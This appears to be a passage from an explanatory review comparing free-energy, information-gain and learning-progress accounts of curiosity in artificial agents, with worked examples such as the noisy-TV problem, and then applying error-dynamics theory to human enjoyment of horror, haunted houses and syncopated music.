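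The justification is weaker for sophisticated inference, the version of G that already plans how to react to each observation. Wei points out that such an agent already counts the reward that information will bring, then adds information gain on top. In the maze example, suppose looking at the cue reduces the animal's reward by 1.2. The information can raise its expected reward by only 1, so a reward-seeker won't look. If looking also earns 0.693 for information gain, as in Cooper and Velasquez's scoring, the total benefit is 1.693, so the animal looks and loses 0.2 in expected reward.

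### How much reward is a nat worth?

Whether that animal overpays depends on how one converts reward into nats. If each unit of reward counts as 10 nats, looking costs a net 2 nats of reward and brings only 0.693 nats of information, so the animal no longer looks. Wei writes this conversion as a number λ that multiplies the rewards before they enter the preference prior. Dividing the total by λ leaves

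reward + information gain / λ

With a very large λ the agent cares only about reward, and with a small one information may distract it from its task.

Cooper and Velasquez claim that active inference removes the need for tuning, because measuring both terms in nats fixes the weight on information at 1. But they put the benchmark's points directly into the formula, which amounts to deciding that one point is worth one nat. Rescaling the points might change the agent's behavior even though the task would be the same.

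On Cooper and Velasquez's main test-selection benchmarks, a weight of 1 came close to maximising reward, and anything from 0.5 to 2 did about as well. A weight of 1 did less well elsewhere. In 100 randomly generated two-state tasks, it was near-optimal in 9% of cases when the agent looked one step ahead and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead. In a simulated inspection of eight components for faults, valuing information raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.0% to 87.9%, but the extra testing lowered the average score from −17.85 to −20.60. Cooper and Velasquez recommend a higher weight where mistakes are dangerous, and advise against their method where the penalty for a wrong choice is no larger than the reward for a right one.

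### Too little and too much curiosity

Other researchers treat the weight openly as a setting. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, call it the curiosity coefficient, β. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

β × information gain − expected regret

Regret here is the agent's own estimate of how far an outcome falls short of the ideal. Li and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require "sufficient curiosity", meaning that at every step at least one action's information gain, multiplied by β, is no smaller than its expected regret. For example, if looking at a cue has an expected regret of 0.1 and an information gain of 0.693 nats, β must be at least about 0.144 for that action to qualify. With less curiosity, the agent may keep repeating actions with low expected regret from which it learns nothing.

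The first guarantee is about learning. Over T steps, the average probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses is at most

β × initial uncertainty / (A × T)

If β changes, the formula uses its highest value. A measures how much more regret the wrong hypotheses predict, on average, than the true one. With β = 1, two equally likely hypotheses and A = 0.1, getting this average down to 5% takes at most 139 steps, and doubling β doubles that limit.

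The assumption about A is more restrictive than it looks. If checking a cue reduces reward by the same amount wherever the food is, A is zero and the formula gives no limit, even though one look would reveal where the food is. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent with no goal, because every outcome then has zero regret. The guarantee applies when the agent's mistaken beliefs make it expect worse outcomes than it will get.

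The other guarantee puts an upper limit on the total regret of an agent searching for the best value of an unknown function. It assumes that regret changes smoothly with the outcome, that a Gaussian process (a statistical model) describes the function, and that the agent's estimate of regret is close to the truth. Errors in that estimate add to the limit, so a constant error raises it at every step. A higher β also raises the limit. Both guarantees are therefore strongest when the agent has just enough curiosity to satisfy the condition.

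The experiments by Li and colleagues mostly fit this picture. In a one-dimensional search with β set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 6, smaller values gave less regret as long as they were sufficient. In simulated pollution monitoring, the agent needed a higher β when its sensor readings revealed less about what it was trying to learn, but too high a value made its estimates worse. Li and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate β and raising it only if the information term stays too small to matter. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) automates this adjustment, raising β when useful information is scarce compared with regret and lowering it as the agent approaches the certainty it needs.

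### Is an adjustable weight compatible with a single principle?

Multiplying information gain by β is formally equivalent to dividing the log preferences by β, since both rank policies in the same order. A very curious agent is then one with weak preferences, and the expected free energy, G, needs no extra term. But the modeller still chooses the strength of the preferences, so the principle doesn't determine how curious an agent will be.

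Researchers could estimate the strength of an agent's preferences from two kinds of choice. Choices between known rewards depend on that strength multiplied by the agent's precision, γ, which sets how consistently it picks the better option. To separate the two numbers, researchers also need choices between options that offer the same reward but different amounts of information. Using these choices fits the model to the curiosity it is supposed to explain, so it should be tested on whether the same two numbers predict exploration in a new task. A β that changes during a task makes this harder. It is equivalent to preferences that weaken when information is scarce and strengthen as the agent becomes more certain, which may be good engineering but doesn't follow from G.

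Reward-based explanations are similarly flexible. Wei cites the complete class theorem, which on one reading implies that for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs would make those choices optimal. Researchers therefore can't use a good fit to exploratory behaviour to choose between the two accounts unless the rewards and beliefs were fixed in advance. The most useful experiments are those where information cannot affect later reward, and people sometimes still pay for it.

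## How do learning-progress accounts differ?

Researchers who build curious machines have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, rather than the free-energy principle. To make the agent curious, they add an intrinsic reward that it computes from its own experience. Information gain could serve as this reward, but it is often hard to compute, so many researchers have used a simpler reward based on the agent's prediction errors.

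### Rewarding errors

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) traces this approach to systems Schmidhuber described in 1990. In these systems, a network learned to predict an agent's sensory input, and the agent received a reward proportional to the network's error. The idea was that a predictor has most to learn where it predicts badly. The agent would go there until the predictor improved and the reward ran out, then move on. The predictor was therefore trained to reduce the same error that the part choosing actions was rewarded for increasing.

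Rewarding an agent for prediction error assumes that its predictor will improve where the error is high. Schmidhuber now calls this assumption optimistic, since the predictor doesn't always improve there. The standard counterexample is the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent watches a television showing static. Every frame is unpredictable and watching more of them doesn't improve its predictions, so the reward never runs out and the agent keeps watching. The agent can also get stuck on a real pattern that its predictor is too limited to learn.

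In 2017 Deepak Pathak and others proposed a partial remedy. They trained a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent had taken in between. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) recounts the group's example of an agent that watches leaves moving in the wind. The leaves don't help the network infer the action, because the agent doesn't move them, so the network learns to leave them out. The agent then gets a reward only for errors in predicting the features that the network keeps.

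Pathak's method works less well when the agent can trigger the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested it on a version of the mountain-car problem in which the agent could choose to replace its observation with random numbers. An agent using the method explored 90.9% of the environment without this option and 12.8% with it. The noise depended on the agent's action, so the method probably treated it as worth predicting.

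### Rewarding improvement

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for reductions in its error instead. This is learning progress:

learning progress = error of the old model − error of the updated model

He specifies that both models must be tested on the same data, ideally everything the agent has observed so far. Otherwise an agent could appear to make progress just by moving to easier material. He also measures error by the number of bits needed to store the data, so learning progress is the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity saved many bits because one short formula covers a large number of observations of falling objects. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

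An agent that seeks learning progress has no reason to stay in a dark room, where it soon has nothing left to learn, or in front of static, where it can't learn anything. Schmidhuber calls both boring. He makes learning the goal and doesn't derive that goal from a deeper principle. He argues that designers should build curiosity in because an agent with limited computing power would take too long to discover that it's useful, especially where external rewards are rare. This resembles the case for information gain as a shortcut to reward.

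Testing two models on the agent's whole history takes a lot of computation, so most systems approximate the test. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), a 2007 method by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others divided the agent's possible sensations and actions into regions and tracked how quickly the error was falling in each. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes another method, which compares the current model with a reference copy that updates more slowly. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* calls learning progress "an abstract target rather than a defined quantity", and the choice of approximation can change what an agent does.

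### Two coins

A fair coin is a simple source of noise. For an agent that estimates the probability of heads by counting, it behaves like the slot machine that paid out half the time. While the counts stay balanced, each toss has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, but the expected information gain about the coin's bias falls with more tosses.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) shows that the part of expected surprisal that isn't information gain is irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew exactly how the coin behaved. It is the counterpart of ambiguity for an agent that is learning parameters. For a new coin with a uniform prior, equivalent to counts of one head and one tail, the 0.693 nats of expected surprisal consist of 0.193 nats of information gain and 0.5 of irreducible entropy. With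 counts of ten heads and ten tails, or a Beta(10,10) prior, the information gain is 0.024 nats and the irreducible entropy is 0.669. An agent rewarded for prediction error receives the same reward in both cases, although in the second almost none of it reflects anything the agent can learn.

Learning progress also falls, but its size depends on how it is measured. If the new coin lands heads, the agent raises its estimate of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. This lowers the surprisal of that toss from 0.693 nats to 0.405, an improvement of 0.288. The improvement is larger than the information gain because the agent is testing its new model on the toss it learned from. On a fresh toss of the same fair coin, the new model would do worse than the old one, with an average surprisal of 0.752 nats instead of 0.693.

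One can avoid this problem by predicting each toss before seeing it and comparing the average error over an earlier period with the average over a later one. The table shows this comparison for a fair coin and a two-headed coin. The agent starts with a uniform prior for each coin and tosses each ten times. The fair coin lands heads three times in the first five tosses and twice in the last five. All figures are in nats per toss.

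| Coin | Average error, tosses 1–5 | Average error, tosses 6–10 | Learning progress | Expected information gain from toss 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | 0.358 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Fair | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.052 | 0.040 |

An agent that follows learning progress will strongly prefer to keep tossing the two-headed coin, because its predictions of that coin have improved much more. An agent that follows information gain will instead slightly prefer the fair coin, because it is a little less certain of that coin's bias.

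This kind of learning progress measures past improvement, while expected information gain predicts how much the agent will learn. To calculate learning progress, the agent needs only a record of its errors, not an explicit posterior, which is a great advantage when its model is a neural network with millions of parameters. But the record can be out of date. Over the next five tosses of the two-headed coin, the average error falls by only another 0.046 nats, about a fifth of the previous improvement. An agent that calculates expected information gain needs a model of its own uncertainty, but it can tell before tossing the coin again that there is little left to learn.

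Learning progress and information gain can overlap. Schmidhuber's 1991 system had a second network that learned to forecast the predictor's improvements, and a 1995 version measured the reward as the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, which is information gain calculated after the observation. The two accounts differ most when learning progress is calculated from past reductions in error and information gain is estimated before the observation.

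### What would each agent choose?

Suppose an agent can spend its time in a dark room, in front of static, on a pattern it could learn with practice, or on one that is too hard for now. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example of something that looks like noise but isn't. A short program generates all of them, but a simple statistical learner can't predict the next digit better than chance.

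The table compares five objectives for an agent that has already learned that the static is random. The information-gain agent seeks information about its model's parameters. The agent that minimises expected free energy (G) does the same but also mildly prefers the dark room.

| Objective | First choice | Response to the pattern that is too hard | Choice after mastering the learnable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
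| Minimal prediction error | Dark room | Avoids it | Dark room or the mastered pattern |
| Maximal prediction error | Static or the hard pattern | Stays while its errors remain high | Static or the hard pattern |
| Learning progress | Learnable pattern | Ignores it until practice starts to help | No preference until something else improves |
| Information gain | Learnable pattern | Pursues it only if the model includes a possible explanation | The hard pattern, or no preference |
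| G | Learnable pattern, if the information outweighs the preference | As for information gain, if that outweighs the preference | Dark room, unless the hard pattern is informative enough |

The accounts differ most clearly on the hard pattern. If an agent's model allows only for coins of different bias, the digits of π, sorted for example into odd and even, look like tosses of a fair coin and soon stop being informative. If its model includes a program for π among many others, the exact formula may give a large information gain, but that doesn't help an agent that can't run all the programs in the time available. Learning progress automatically reflects this limit because it measures what the learner has achieved, rather than what an ideal reasoner could have inferred from the same digits.

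But a learner can also give up too early. In some subjects, people practise for a long time before their predictions improve. An agent that follows measured progress will probably quit before then, unless it has some other reason to persist.

### Noise that carries information

Noise eventually stops providing information about parameters, but it can keep providing information about hidden states. Suppose an agent knows that a die is fair, and its model treats the face that lands upwards as a hidden state. Before the agent looks, the six faces are equally likely, so looking resolves ln 6, or 1.792 nats, of uncertainty. Every later throw resolves the same amount, even though the agent learns nothing more about the die itself. If looking has no drawbacks and no other action is better, minimising G will keep the agent watching the die.

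The noise screen in the earlier cue example was uninformative because the only hidden state was the location of the food. If the modeller adds "what the screen is showing" as a hidden state, each look at the same screen provides 0.693 nats of information. An agent that minimises G is therefore unaffected by noise only if its model doesn't count the noise as a hidden state. The formula doesn't determine which random events count as hidden states.

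Watching the die is not necessarily a mistake; people check the results of lotteries they haven't entered. But a designer who wants an agent to learn how the world works has to stop it from collecting such facts indefinitely, for example by giving more weight to information about parameters.

### When the world changes

An agent that follows simple learning progress can avoid a familiar task after the task changes. Suppose its average error has settled at 0.2 and then jumps to 0.9 because the rules are different. Its learning progress is −0.7, so it would avoid the task even though it now has something new to learn.

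In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) recommend ignoring the sign, so that the change counts as +0.7 and draws the agent back to the task. The same rule makes an agent return to a skill it has begun to forget. They argue that the rule also fits human behaviour better, since in one experiment people's rate of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task.

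However, the absolute value makes noise harder to ignore. If the error in an activity is 0.2 or 0.8 at random, the average change from one attempt to the next is zero, because rises and falls cancel out. But the average absolute change is 0.3, so the agent would find the activity permanently interesting. It can reduce this effect by averaging its errors over many attempts before comparing them, but it will then be slower to notice a real change.

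Information gain can't be negative, so it doesn't need this correction, but it has a related weakness. An agent that assumes the world never changes will become so confident in its old model that it expects to learn almost nothing from checking it. To give the agent a reason to check before its errors rise, the modeller has to include the possibility of change in the agent's model.

Chartouny and colleagues note that researchers have also measured progress by the percentage of correct answers, by competence at a goal and by the precision of an internal model, and conclude that there is no standard formula. Learning-progress theories are therefore flexible in much the same way as active inference, where the modeller chooses the world model and the preferences.

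### Estimating what can't be learned

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several rewards in a grid of 900 squares, each of which showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each square in the learnable half of the grid showed the same pattern on every visit, while each square in the noisy half showed a new random one. The agent started on the edge of the noisy half and moved for 35,000 steps, and Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well its model predicted the learnable squares. They repeated this five times for each reward.

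| Reward | Average final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Bonus for rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error soon spent all its time among the noisy squares. Rewarding learning progress instead helped a great deal, but that agent still did worse than one that moved at random. Random movement worked well here because there were no obstacles, so the agent reached the learnable half often enough.

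Bhaskara and Wang attribute the weak result for learning progress to the way the agent measured it. The agent compared its error before and after a single update, on a single observation, which gives a very noisy estimate of how much it can still learn. Their alternative is to train a second network, the critic, to predict how large the error will be once learning is complete:

reward = current error − predicted final error

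For a pattern the agent can master, the predicted final error should be close to zero, so the agent is rewarded for nearly all of its current error. For noise, the current and predicted final errors are almost equal, so the reward is close to zero. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how predictable a square is, not what the square shows. Its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level on the random squares after about 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent with the critic spent 70.9% of its time on the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement.

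This reward is closely related to information gain. If the error is surprisal and the critic is accurate, the predicted final error is the irreducible entropy, and subtracting it from the expected surprisal leaves information gain. The version of learning progress that performed best in this experiment is therefore also the closest to active inference, though the agent computes it without an explicit posterior. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested it only on this grid.

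### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues also use a second network, but theirs looks back. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, the agent updates its world model at regular intervals, and an error model learns how large the previous version's errors typically were in each situation. The reward is

predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The error model replaces a stored copy of the old world model. Its main advantage is that it averages over many observations, so chance affects the reward less.

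Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that the two are zero in exactly the same cases. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more information always means more reward, but the theorem doesn't establish this. An observation with a small information gain could still earn a larger reward than a much more informative one. The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise and an idealised form of learning. It sets no upper limit on the reward for nearly uninformative noise, so the evidence that the method resists noise has to come from experiments.

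In a test with images of handwritten digits, one image always led to the same next image and another led to a random one. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method designed to filter out noise took about 400 steps and for a while gave a higher reward for the random images.

The agents also explored a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions. Across three versions of the maze, two of them noisy, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 positions, about 95 more than agents using the next best method. They visited the most positions in both noisy versions, but agents rewarded for unfamiliar observations visited slightly more in the version without noise.

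The difference was larger in the mountain-car test. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the environment, while a method that rewards disagreement among several models covered 91.2%. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67.0% and the other method 61.0%. Learning Progress Monitoring also got the highest score in four of six comparisons on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that most curious agents never score, it made progress within 20 million steps, while a well-known novelty bonus needed 50 million. Overall, it explored somewhat less than other methods in predictable environments, but noise reduced its exploration much less.

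### Rewards from a model that learns as it reads

To avoid retraining a network every time an agent measures its progress, Elmoznino and colleagues used in-context learning, the ability of a sequence model, such as a large language model, to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. They first trained a model on many similar environments. In a new environment, the model's predictions improve as it receives the agent's observations. One can then measure how useful an observation was by hiding it from the model and checking how much worse the model predicts what came later.

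They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment where one state leads to another. This is because an observation can improve the agent's predictions without teaching it anything about how the world works. For example, seeing rain now helps someone predict whether it will be raining in a minute, even if they already understand the weather perfectly.

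The result is more favourable when each outcome depends only on the agent's latest action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments. On average, the information gain is then at least as large as the improvement in predicting later observations, and no larger than the improvement in predicting the observation just made. With the new coin, seeing one toss improves the agent's prediction of one later toss by 0.057 nats, averaged over the coins it considers possible. Summed over more and more later tosses, the improvement rises towards the information gain of 0.193 nats. The improvement on the toss just seen is 0.288 nats. Elmoznino and colleagues measure this last quantity by having the model predict the result of an imaginary repeat of the same experiment.

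They tested these rewards on three tasks: mapping an unknown surface, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones. In the two games, agents rewarded for surprisal did well without noise. The researchers then made results unreliable for one colour in Mastermind and one type of stone in the potion game. Agents rewarded for surprisal now learned less than agents that acted at random, while both learning-progress rewards still worked well.

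In the mapping task, measurements were noisier in some squares of a checkerboard than in others. As the surprisal-seeking agent trained, it collected more reward but found out less about the surface. The learning-progress agents chose the less noisy squares and did as well as an agent trained directly to produce an accurate map. Much of this success depends on first training the sequence model on suitable environments. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that the model may predict less well when a curious agent collects observations unlike its training data.

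### Noise and the free-energy principle

Tinker and colleagues tested a form of curiosity derived from expected free energy. Their agent's world model compresses each observation into a set of hidden variables. The agent's curiosity reward is the divergence between its beliefs about these variables before and after an observation. This divergence is the complexity term of variational free energy. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a later paper on the same scheme, points out that the world model learns to make this term smaller while the agent learns to choose actions that make it larger.

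The 2024 experiments took place in simulated mazes. In one, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, and a more distant exit behind an obstacle gave either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The distant exit was better on average, but an agent had to pass up an easy reward to discover this. In some runs, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at random at every step. Tinker and colleagues trained 360 agents of each of six types. The types differed in whether they received a reward for prediction error, for changes in beliefs about hidden states or for neither, and in whether they received a bonus for varied actions.

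The changing walls made the agents that were curious about prediction errors less likely to find the better exit, and some went round in circles watching the colours. The agents that were curious about hidden states did as well with the changing walls as without them. The results were similar in a series of larger mazes where the correct exit moved. With ordinary walls, both kinds of curiosity worked best when combined with the bonus for varied actions.

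The colours didn't act like the throws of a die, each providing new information about a state, probably because the world model learns to predict the next observation. The present colour of a randomly changing wall doesn't help with that prediction, and recording it increases complexity, so the model does better by leaving it out. If this explanation is right, a wall that changed at random but kept each colour for several steps could still be a distraction, because its present colour would help predict the next observation.

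The free-energy principle doesn't guarantee this resistance to noise. Tinker and colleagues found their settings through extensive trial and error, and they acknowledge that it can be hard to choose weights that make the agent ignore useless noise. They also capped the curiosity reward at 1 per step. None of their agents used learning progress, so the experiment shows that seeking changes in belief can work better than seeking errors, but doesn't compare it with seeking improvement.

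Their agent also resembles a learning-progress agent in that it calculates the reward after each observation, from how much its beliefs actually changed, and learns from experience which actions tend to produce such changes. The agents in the T-shaped maze instead worked out the expected information gain of each plan in advance.

### Where the predictions differ

The free-energy and learning-progress accounts both predict that an agent will lose interest in tasks it has mastered and in noise it has recognised as noise, so an experiment that offers only these and a learnable task can't distinguish between the two accounts.

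Learning-progress accounts differ from the free-energy account in how they treat activities the agent has never tried. An agent that seeks information gain can find a new activity attractive before its first attempt, because its model represents how little it knows. An agent that follows measured progress has no measurements for a new activity, so it has to try the activity for some other reason, such as random exploration, or assume that the activity will resemble something it has done before.

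The accounts also make different predictions about a learner who has stopped improving. A student might make no progress on a problem for an hour but still consider several solutions plausible. Learning-progress accounts predict that she will turn to something else, while information-gain accounts predict that she will continue if she can think of a test that would distinguish between the solutions.

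An isolated fact should interest an agent that minimises G, but not one that wants better predictions in general. Suppose each agent can open a sealed envelope to find out whether a coin tossed yesterday landed heads. Opening it provides 0.693 nats of information about a hidden state, so the first agent will open it if doing so has no drawbacks. The second has no reason to, because the result won't improve its predictions of anything else.

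Schmidhuber's agent receives a reward whenever it finds a shorter description of its past observations, even if it has observed nothing new. A mathematician would earn this reward by noticing that two old results follow from one idea. Standard expected free energy, by contrast, scores the information that future observations are expected to bring, so it gives an agent no incentive to rethink past ones. Active-inference agents can simplify their models between observations, as in the coloured-ball task, but they do so because the modeller has scheduled it, not because they expect to gain anything.

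The accounts also explain practising a skill differently. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes how Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan distinguished knowledge-based motives from competence-based ones. *Subjective functions* (2025) uses the term "competence progress" for improvement in performance that guides which goals an agent pursues. A child learning to stand may predict accurately that she will fall, and still keep trying because she stays up a little longer each time. A competence-progress account explains this directly. To explain it with G, a modeller would have to give the child a preference for standing or uncertainty about which movements will keep her upright.

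## Can the theory explain why people enjoy surprise?

People also seek surprises that don't seem to teach them anything, such as rollercoasters and horror films. Sun and Firestone add cases with little or no surprise left in them, such as replaying a favourite song or rereading a cherished poem. They also cite the dying patient's last trip. In defending the theory, Seth and colleagues asked whether it would explain rollercoasters and poetry, and answered "In the details, perhaps not". They also called such behaviour rare, but Petrova (2025), in *The psychology of scary fun*, reports a study in which the vast majority of children enjoyed activities that were both scary and fun.

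Keeping errors low in the long run justifies exploring only as far as it is useful, but people seem to value novelty and play beyond their usefulness. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, calls this the "Merely Modest Exploration Trap". Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, add that models of information-seeking explain why an agent would explore, but not why exploring should feel good.

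### Doing better than expected

Their answer is a theory called error dynamics, which links feelings to how fast prediction error falls. It builds on a 2013 proposal by Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli. In later versions the agent also has an expectation about its own progress, so in its simplest form the theory amounts to

feeling = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

Learning progress is the first term on the right. Error dynamics therefore takes learning progress into predictive processing and measures it against an expectation.

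Suppose a juggler's error falls from 10 to 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 over four practice sessions, and she expects it to fall by 1 each time. Her feelings, measured as the actual fall minus the expected fall, are +1, +1, 0 and −0.5. An agent rewarded for learning progress would find all four sessions rewarding because the error falls in each, but the juggler finds the last one frustrating.

These feelings also guide action by changing how much confidence (precision) the agent has in its actions. Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, give the example of someone who has just moved to a new city. If a route works better than she expected, she trusts it more and may make it a habit. If her usual train keeps disappointing her, she takes a taxi. She stops enjoying steady success once she expects it, so she looks for something else she predicts badly but could learn to predict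 well. Miller and colleagues call such agents "slope-chasers", after a term that Big Think credits to Clark.

### Play and games

In *Play in Predictive Minds*, Andersen, Kiverstein and colleagues (2021) describe play as deliberately seeking or creating surprising situations when other demands allow it. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, use the term "consumable error" for surprises that a player can expect to resolve. A sloping tree beside a celebrity's villa offers plenty, while a smooth pole in an empty car park offers very little, because most people can't climb it and would see nothing new from the top. Games supply consumable error artificially. A player who adopts a goal predicts that she will reach it, then works to remove the difference between that prediction and the current state of the game.

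Game designers usually aim for even odds of success. The psychologist John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation explains why this might work. In his theory, a task's attraction is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success and the factor 1 − p reflects that success means more when it is less likely. The product is 0.25 for even odds but only 0.09 when the chance of success is 90% or 10%.

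Deterding and colleagues point out that two popular genres don't fit this formula. Idle games guarantee progress even if the player does nothing, while in Soulslike games even skilled players fail repeatedly. They argue that both genres regularly let players reduce uncertainty faster than expected. In an Idle game, the player's resources grow faster and faster. In a Soulslike game, a long run of failures presumably lowers expectations so much that a small advance exceeds them.

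This could be right, but it is hard to test without measuring what players expect. Someone who has watched her resources grow faster and faster for a week should expect that to continue. If she keeps playing, one can say her expectations haven't caught up, and if she stops, one can say they have.

### Fear for fun

Miller and colleagues apply the theory to horror films. Film monsters often have features of predators that people evolved to notice, such as sharp teeth and a habit of ambush. A chainsaw is a clumsy weapon, but it has teeth and roars like a predator. Familiar conventions keep the uncertainty manageable, since viewers can tell from the music that an attack is coming and know that one capable woman usually survives. *The Blair Witch Project* dropped most of these conventions, which made it more challenging for experienced viewers. Viewers can also adjust the difficulty by covering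 their eyes or turning down the lights.

According to Miller and colleagues, people who watch horror films learn about threats and about their own reactions. An anxious viewer may discover that her fear rises, peaks and then subsides. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which people who had seen more horror films reported greater resilience early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though people who are already resilient may watch more horror.

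Jump scares are harder to explain as learning. Often the tension builds and nothing happens, which Miller and colleagues compare to gambling, where a cue followed by a reward half the time is the most arousing. But if scares came at random, viewers would never get better at predicting them. They would only resolve the same uncertainty repeatedly, like someone watching a die being thrown. The theory can explain the pleasure only by including rises and falls in prediction error within a single scene.

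For example, a rollercoaster rider knows that the drop will be a shock, but on her first ride she underestimates how quickly she will recover. The figures below are invented.

| Moment | Error | Actual fall | Expected fall, first ride | Feeling, first ride | Feeling with accurate expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| First drop | 5 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Next bend | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
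| End | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

If feelings add up, the ride is pleasant overall only because she ended with an error of 1 when she expected 3. Once she knows what to expect, the ride is no longer pleasant overall. This fits people who lose interest after a few rides, but not enthusiasts who keep coming back. A defender could say that relief counts for more than alarm, but that would be a further assumption.

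An early experiment described in *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* gives the theory partial support. Viewers liked suspenseful programmes best when the ending resolved the suspense, but they also liked ones that left it unresolved. Resolution therefore seems to account for only part of the enjoyment.

Miller and colleagues also suggest that some people, including those who have lived through violence, watch horror because it confirms their belief that the world is dangerous. If horror can attract people either by giving them errors they can reduce or by confirming what they already expect, its popularity alone is not evidence for error dynamics.

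### The haunted house

The best-known evidence comes from a commercial haunted house in Vejle, Denmark. The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* describes nearly 50 rooms where zombies and other monsters leapt out at visitors. For *Playing With Fear* (2020), Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart-rate monitors and filmed them at the most frightening points. Afterwards the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment, overall and for three specific jump scares.

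Enjoyment rose with fear up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. *Not too scary, not too tame* (Warren, 2020) puts the peak at about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. Enjoyment had a similar relationship with small changes in heart rate over a few seconds, while fear had a linear relationship with larger heart-rate fluctuations.

The study took place in a realistic setting and didn't rely only on what people said. But it measured fear and arousal, not prediction error. A visitor may be terrified by a man with a chainsaw whom he fully expected to meet. To test error dynamics directly, the researchers would have needed to know what visitors expected and whether their predictions improved. Warren lists other possible reasons why enjoyment fell at high levels of fear. Visitors may have felt overwhelmed, forgotten that they were safe, or disliked the physical symptoms.

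An earlier haunted-house study also makes a single ideal level of fear seem unlikely. The Psychologist reports that some visitors tried to maximise their fear and others tried to minimise it. The first group was much more frightened, but both groups were equally satisfied. Error dynamics is compatible with each person having a different ideal level, but researchers would then have to estimate each person's level before they could predict that person's enjoyment.

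### Rhythm and the urge to move

Music makes it easier to control how predictable an experience is. *The Pleasurable Urge to Move to Music* (Matthews, Stupacher and Vuust, 2023) reviews studies of syncopation, in which notes fall on weak beats and silences on strong ones. Listeners, usually sitting still, rate how much pleasure a rhythm gives them and how much it makes them want to move. Both ratings tend to be highest for moderately syncopated rhythms. When listeners gave the two ratings in separate sessions, the correlation was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.81), so pleasure and the urge to move are related but distinct.

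In this account, the listener's world model is the metre, the pattern of strong and weak beats. A very simple rhythm never violates the metre, while a very complex one prevents her from finding a metre at all, so she has no confident predictions to violate. A moderately syncopated rhythm produces clear errors that she can resolve by adjusting her model or by tapping her foot, which adds input that matches the metre. Tapping does increase pleasure and the urge to move. How well people think they are keeping time predicts their ratings of these feelings better than how well they actually keep it, which fits the idea that feelings depend on how well people think they are doing.

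In earlier predictive-processing accounts, the appeal of moderate syncopation came from the number of strongly weighted prediction errors it produces. Matthews and colleagues instead attribute it to learning progress. They illustrate the difference with scat singing. In the middle of a heavy metal song, it would be a large surprise and hard to fit into the listener's model of the genre. In a jazz standard, it might still surprise the listener but would be easy to accommodate.

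The inverted U is flatter in older people and in people with Parkinson's disease, possibly because their model of the metre is weaker. However, Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine, which also affects movement and reward, so the flatter curve could have a cause other than prediction.

### What an inverted U can show

An inverted U rules out theories in which more surprise is always better or always worse, but it does little to distinguish between the many theories that predict a peak in the middle. Wilhelm Wundt proposed such a curve for the intensity of a stimulus in the nineteenth century. Atkinson's formula produces one, and so does the theory of flow, in which people enjoy challenges that match their skills. *The role of excitement and enjoyment* interprets the haunted-house result as showing an optimal level of arousal. In music, the older and newer predictive-processing accounts both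 predict an inverted U.

An average can also differ from the pattern in individuals. If every visitor enjoyed the haunted house more and more until reaching a personal breaking point, and these points varied, average enjoyment could still rise and fall smoothly.

A better test would hold the current prediction error constant and vary how fast it is falling. Suppose a listener predicts two rhythms equally badly but is improving on only one. A theory based on the level of surprise predicts that she will like both equally, while error dynamics predicts that she will prefer the one she is learning, as long as she is improving faster than she expected. Her favourite level of complexity should also rise with practice.

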